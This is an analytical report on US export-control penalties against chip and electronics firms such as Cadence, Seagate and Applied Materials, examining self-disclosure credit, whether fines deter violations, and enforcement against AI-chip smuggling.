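Cadence might also have avoided a guilty plea if it had disclosed the violations instead of using those months to move the contracts to Phytium. Under its policy, the Justice Department's National Security Division normally offers a non-prosecution agreement, without a fine, to companies that disclose violations, cooperate fully and correct the problem. Aggravating facts can rule this out, and sales to a military university linked to nuclear simulations might have done so.

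| Company | Voluntary self-disclosure | Value of transactions | Amount paid or agreed | Penalty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | Yes | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 0.03 |
| Exyte (2026) | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 |
| Bosch (2026) | Unclear | $72 million | $36 million | 0.50 |
| Cadence (2025) | No | $45.3 million | $140.6 million, including forfeiture | 3.1 |

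GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, received the most lenient treatment. According to BIS's order of November 2024, it sent 74 shipments of wafers without a licence to SJ Semiconductor, an SMIC affiliate on the US Entity List. The company blamed a data-entry error made before SJ Semiconductor was listed. It reported the shipments itself and cooperated with BIS, which fined it about 3% of the goods' value.

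Disclosure accounts for only part of that leniency. If BIS considered the case non-egregious, disclosure lowered the ceiling on the base penalty from $17.1 million to about $8.6 million. BIS chose to reduce the penalty further, to $500,000, and a clerical mistake would have counted in the company's favor even without disclosure.

Exyte's penalty exceeded the cap on the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation, so OEE either considered the case egregious or raised the penalty because of aggravating facts. Without the disclosure, the cap would have been twice as high, whether or not the case was egregious. Disclosure may well have saved Exyte money, but the company still paid a far larger share than GlobalFoundries.

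*Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that Bosch, the German engineering company, sold export-controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. The Justice Department reportedly declined to prosecute. The penalty was half the value of the sales, the maximum for a disclosed violation that is not egregious, which would fit a company that came forward. But BIS could have reached the same figure in an undisclosed case by giving credit for cooperation, so the ratio alone does not show what Bosch gained from disclosure.

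Seagate also complicates the comparison. It had denied breaking the rules, yet its penalty ratio was about half of Exyte's, probably because its sales were so large. The companies' conduct also differed. GlobalFoundries made a clerical error, while Cadence's staff hid a military customer for years, so BIS would probably have treated the two very differently even if both had disclosed their violations.

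Published penalties leave out most companies that come forward, because BIS usually closes their cases without a fine. GlobalFoundries and Exyte are among the few that came forward and were still fined. The settlements cannot show how many of the companies BIS didn't fine would have been caught if they had stayed silent.

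## Whether the penalties deter, and what they mean for AI chips

The penalties range from 3 per cent of the value of the sales to more than four times that value.

| Company | Value of transactions | Penalty | Penalty ratio | Years from last violation to settlement | Voluntary self-disclosure | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.105 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | About 1½ | None reported | None reported |
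| GlobalFoundries (2024) | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 0.03 | — | Yes | None reported |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million | $140.6 million, including forfeiture | 3.1 | About 4½ | No | Guilty plea |
| Exyte (2026) | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 | — | Yes | None reported |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | About 3½ | None reported | Investigation closed without action |
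| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 0.50 | About 2 | Unclear | Reported declination |
| Coastal PVA (2026) | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 | — | No | None reported |

Cadence is the only company here with a conviction. It was sentenced on 6 August 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*.

### A simple test of deterrence

Suppose a violation earns a company a profit G, and the company pays a penalty P if the government catches it. If the chance of detection is q, the company gains G − qP on average. The violation loses money on average only when q is greater than G/P, the break-even chance of detection, so a penalty deters better when G/P is low.

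BIS estimated that Seagate's $300 million penalty was more than twice its net profit from the sales. A company in Seagate's position would therefore have come out ahead on average unless it expected BIS to catch it almost half the time. Payment by instalments weakens the deterrent further. If it reduced the penalty's value to about $264 million in mid-2023, the break-even chance of being caught could have been as high as 57 per cent.

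At the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value, the break-even chance is half the profit margin. The table shows the break-even chance for three assumed margins, under both the current maximum and the maximum of four times the transaction value that Congress is considering.

| Assumed profit margin | Break-even chance at the current maximum | Break-even chance at the proposed maximum |
|---|---|---|
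| 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 15% |

If Applied Materials made 30 cents of profit on each dollar of its shipments to SMIC, its penalty would deter a similar company that saw more than a 15 per cent chance of detection. An AI-chip seller with a 60 per cent margin would be deterred only if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance. The same maximum penalty therefore deters sellers of more profitable products less.

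A company may also stand to gain more than its profit on the unlawful sales. Applied feared that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year in business, most of it from other products. If it earned more than 25 cents on each dollar of that business, one year's profit would exceed the $252.5 million penalty. A company that believed it had to break the rules to keep such a customer could profit even if it was certain to be caught.

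Nobody knows the chance of detection, because BIS can count only the violations it finds. Cadence sold to a military university that was using another name for more than five years, and Cadence's own compliance staff connected the two names before BIS sent a subpoena.

The test does not account for delay, which makes a penalty cheaper. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a payment made three and a half years after the last sale costs about a sixth less than an immediate one. The test also leaves out consequences that strengthen deterrence. A company under investigation may lose licences or customers, and it risks a denial order. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and a sales manager willing to risk the shareholders' money may be far more careful about risking prison.

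The test also assumes that somebody knows a sale is unlawful and weighs the risk. That describes Cadence's sales staff in China, but BIS concluded that Seagate and Applied had misread the rules, and Coastal said it had not known about the rule it broke. A large penalty can work on companies like the last three only by persuading them to spend more on legal advice and checks, or to ask BIS before they ship.

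### The eighteen-fold claim

Officials cite a steep rise in penalties as evidence that enforcement has changed. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that penalties had risen "more than 18-fold", from $16 million in calendar year 2024 to $324 million in calendar year 2025 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). These totals combine civil and criminal cases. According to BIS, civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million.

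BIS does not list the cases behind the $324 million. Its totals for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, come to $278.8 million, excluding Cadence's $45.3 million forfeiture. Adding the forfeiture gives $324.1 million, so the calendar-year figure appears to be the fiscal-year total plus that forfeiture. If so, it includes four civil settlements from late 2024, worth $4.4 million, that should be counted in the earlier period of the comparison.

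Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the total. Cadence accounts for $219 million. A fraud prosecution over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines accounts for another $75 million, nearly all of it one man's forfeiture. Everything else comes to about $30 million, less than twice the total for 2024.

The Cadence figure is also larger than what the company paid. It does not subtract the credits that the two agencies gave for each other's penalties, and BIS lists the criminal fine as $78.5 million, $6 million more than in the plea agreement. Counting only the $140.6 million that Cadence paid would reduce the 2025 total to about $246 million, still roughly fifteen times the figure for 2024.

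The choice of 2024 as the baseline matters more, because it leaves out the Seagate penalty. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* records $303.4 million in civil penalties, $300 million of it from Seagate, and another $14.1 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. The total, $317.5 million, is 2 per cent less than the 2025 figure. No case in 2024 was of comparable size. One of that year's larger civil penalties was the $5.8 million BIS imposed on TE Connectivity after the company disclosed its own violations.

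In November 2026 a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026) called the rise eighteen-fold "over the Biden administration". That is wrong, because the Seagate settlement also took place under Biden. The figures support only a rise compared with one quiet year.

Activity changed much less than the money did, as the two annual reports show.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
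| Civil penalties | $303.4 million | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $14.1 million | $170.8 million |
| Convictions | 67 | 65 |
| Completed administrative actions | 147 | 53 |
| Warning letters | 515 | 455 |
| Shipments detained | 634 | 705 |
| Seizures | 185 | 232 |
| Checks on foreign buyers and users | 1,509 | 1,840 |

The checks, detentions and seizures most directly affect the chance of detection, and all three rose by 11 to 25 per cent. Indictments also rose, from 112 in calendar 2024 to 162 in 2025.

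Civil penalties rose sharply in 2026. Applied Materials, Bosch and Exyte together agreed to pay $290 million, which is more than two and a half times the civil total for 2025 but still slightly below the civil total for fiscal 2023.

### Officials and critics

Kessler told Congress that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this had "changed dramatically". His evidence was the size of the penalties, which shows little about how companies responded. In February, two weeks after the Applied settlement, his assistant secretary for export enforcement had told a House subcommittee that the maximum penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

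It is too early to tell whether the recent settlements deter violations. Applied's violations ended in 2022 and Cadence's in 2021, so their penalties could only influence later decisions. The Seagate penalty is a slightly better test, and the result is discouraging. BIS announced that record penalty, for sales to Huawei, in April 2023, but Bosch reportedly kept selling controlled goods and software to Huawei until 2024. Still, one company's conduct is weak evidence, and others may have stopped without anyone noticing.

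Critics argue that BIS is raising penalties while giving companies less help to comply. CSIS said that government-led training and outreach had slowed, and Powers (2026) complained in *Mind the Gap* that BIS was engaging less with industry. The law firm Miller & Chevalier found that public engagement and average licensing speed both fell between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

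BIS's own figures suggest a milder problem. Its exporter helpline answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, and licence applications took an average of 62 days in calendar 2025, up from 60 in 2024. But the rise in calls could also mean that exporters were more confused. The critics' argument is strongest for cases like Seagate and Applied, where a clear answer before the first shipment might have prevented the violations, and weak for deliberate smuggling, where people already know they are breaking the rules.

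### How the rules reach AI chips

AI developers train and run large models on specialised processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan. The United States bars China from buying the most advanced ones. In February 2026 Bill Huizenga, the chairman of a House subcommittee on export controls, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. He called them America's most advanced AI chips (Huizenga, 2026, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*).

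US law can apply to chips made abroad. Seagate's drives came under the FDP rule because of the machines that made and inspected their parts, and the rule can apply to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, for the same reason. It is usually harder to determine what the seller knew about the final customer than whether the rule applies.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, made a chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, that matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The research firm TechInsights found the TSMC-made chip by taking the processor apart, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. If BIS relied on the Huawei version of the FDP rule, it would have to show that TSMC knew of Huawei's part in the deal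 or ignored signs of it.

Cadence had such warning signs in its own files and from its technicians' visits to the campus. An AI-chip seller may have much less evidence. If it sells to a distributor, which sells to a server company, which sells to a data centre, the evidence about the final user may be in the files of a firm it has never dealt with. But not asking about the final user is still risky, because BIS can treat ignored warning signs as knowledge.

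New rules make what a seller knew less important. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule published in November, requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

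The licence requirement simplifies enforcement. Previously, BIS might have had to prove that an exporter knew its Malaysian customer would send chips on to China. Now an exporter that ships to that customer without a required licence commits a civil violation whether or not it suspected anything. But a buyer can lie on a licence application, so investigators will still have to find out where the chips went.

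### Charges and penalties over AI chips

Most public cases over AI chips so far have been criminal prosecutions of alleged smugglers. According to the joint statement of 17 November 2026, there had been 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office. The allegations involve billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro. The charges are unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant, though Cadence's plea showed that a company can also be held responsible for its employees' crimes.

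The two departments issued the joint statement because of public attention to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation, and gave this account of the case:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
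- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". At least five months passed between the opening of the investigation and Nvidia's decision to stop selling. The departments did not report how many chips Megaspeed bought in that time.

Official accounts do not mention a civil penalty over AI chips against any major chip designer, foundry or server maker. BIS's full list of civil settlements for fiscal 2025 contains none. The closest is a $4.25 million settlement with Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, which had sent power controllers and similar parts to Huawei. Kessler's list of leading cases in July 2026 included no such penalty either, and the November statement described only criminal charges. These 2026 lists were selective, so a smaller settlement could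 be missing from them. Peters told Congress that prosecutors in Texas and Florida had charged "entities" as well as people with smuggling AI chips. A court could fine any of those entities that are convicted.

TSMC faces the largest potential penalty among the known inquiries. In April 2025 The Japan Times (2025) carried a report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that it could pay $1 billion or more to settle. Under the current maximum, a penalty that large would generally require at least $500 million in unlawful sales. The inquiry had apparently not led to such a penalty by February 2026, when BIS called Applied's $252.5 million its second-largest standalone penalty, after Seagate's. Neither Kessler nor the November statement mentions a later $1 billion settlement, which would have been an obvious example, so the inquiry is probably either still open or closed without a penalty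 of that size.

### Established companies and short-lived resellers

A large penalty threatens a company only if the company has something to lose. Nvidia, TSMC and Applied Materials have factories, cash or valuable contracts, and they expect to be in business for decades. A reseller set up to move a few shipments may have no assets by the time investigators arrive.

Suppose a reseller makes a $10 million profit on $100 million of smuggled servers and pays it out to its owners, leaving $2 million in the company. BIS could impose a penalty of up to $200 million but might collect only $2 million. The break-even chance of detection would then be 500 per cent, so the owners would make money even if BIS caught the company every time, unless the government could recover the profits or imprison the owners. A denial order would not help much if they could start again under another name.

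Seizing the goods works better against such a business. If the reseller has paid $90 million for servers it expects to sell for $100 million, a seizure costs it the $90 million. It would lose money on average if officials stopped more than one shipment in ten, however little it had in the bank. Prison can also deter people when fines do not, provided they are within reach of US courts or of a government willing to extradite them.

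Fines can still affect resellers indirectly by giving chip designers and server makers a reason to check their customers. A reseller that cannot buy chips cannot smuggle them. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed cut off supply in this way without any penalty. The effect of fines depends on whether manufacturers believe BIS will hold them responsible for sales several steps down the supply chain, and the settlements offer little evidence on that. Cadence and Applied dealt directly with the customers that caused their violations. Coastal's case is more relevant because it sold through distributors, but the case was small and BIS suspended the penalty.

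### Proposals for higher maximums

H.R. 5853, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would raise the statutory maximum penalty from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation, or from twice to four times the value of the transaction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to none on 22 April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*, 2025). Senators Kennedy and Kim introduced a matching bill.

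Peters supported higher limits, pointing out that the law on arms exports already allows about $1.2 million per violation. The bill would have raised the maximum for Applied's shipments from $252.5 million to $505 million. Coastal's maximum would have risen from $6.7 million to $21.6 million, because the fixed sum applies to each of its 18 small sales.

A higher statutory maximum would have a narrower effect than those figures suggest. Under BIS's present guidance, the base penalty in a non-egregious case depends on the transaction value, so the change would raise the ceiling only in egregious cases unless BIS also rewrote the guidance. BIS does not always impose the existing maximum either, and Seagate paid less than 14 per cent of it.

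The administration has also asked for more investigators. Its fiscal 2027 budget request would raise BIS's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, its enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and its enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. In the simple test, doubling the chance of detection deters a solvent company as much as doubling the penalty. A larger fine would hardly deter a reseller with no money to pay it, but more investigators could lead to more seizures and arrests.
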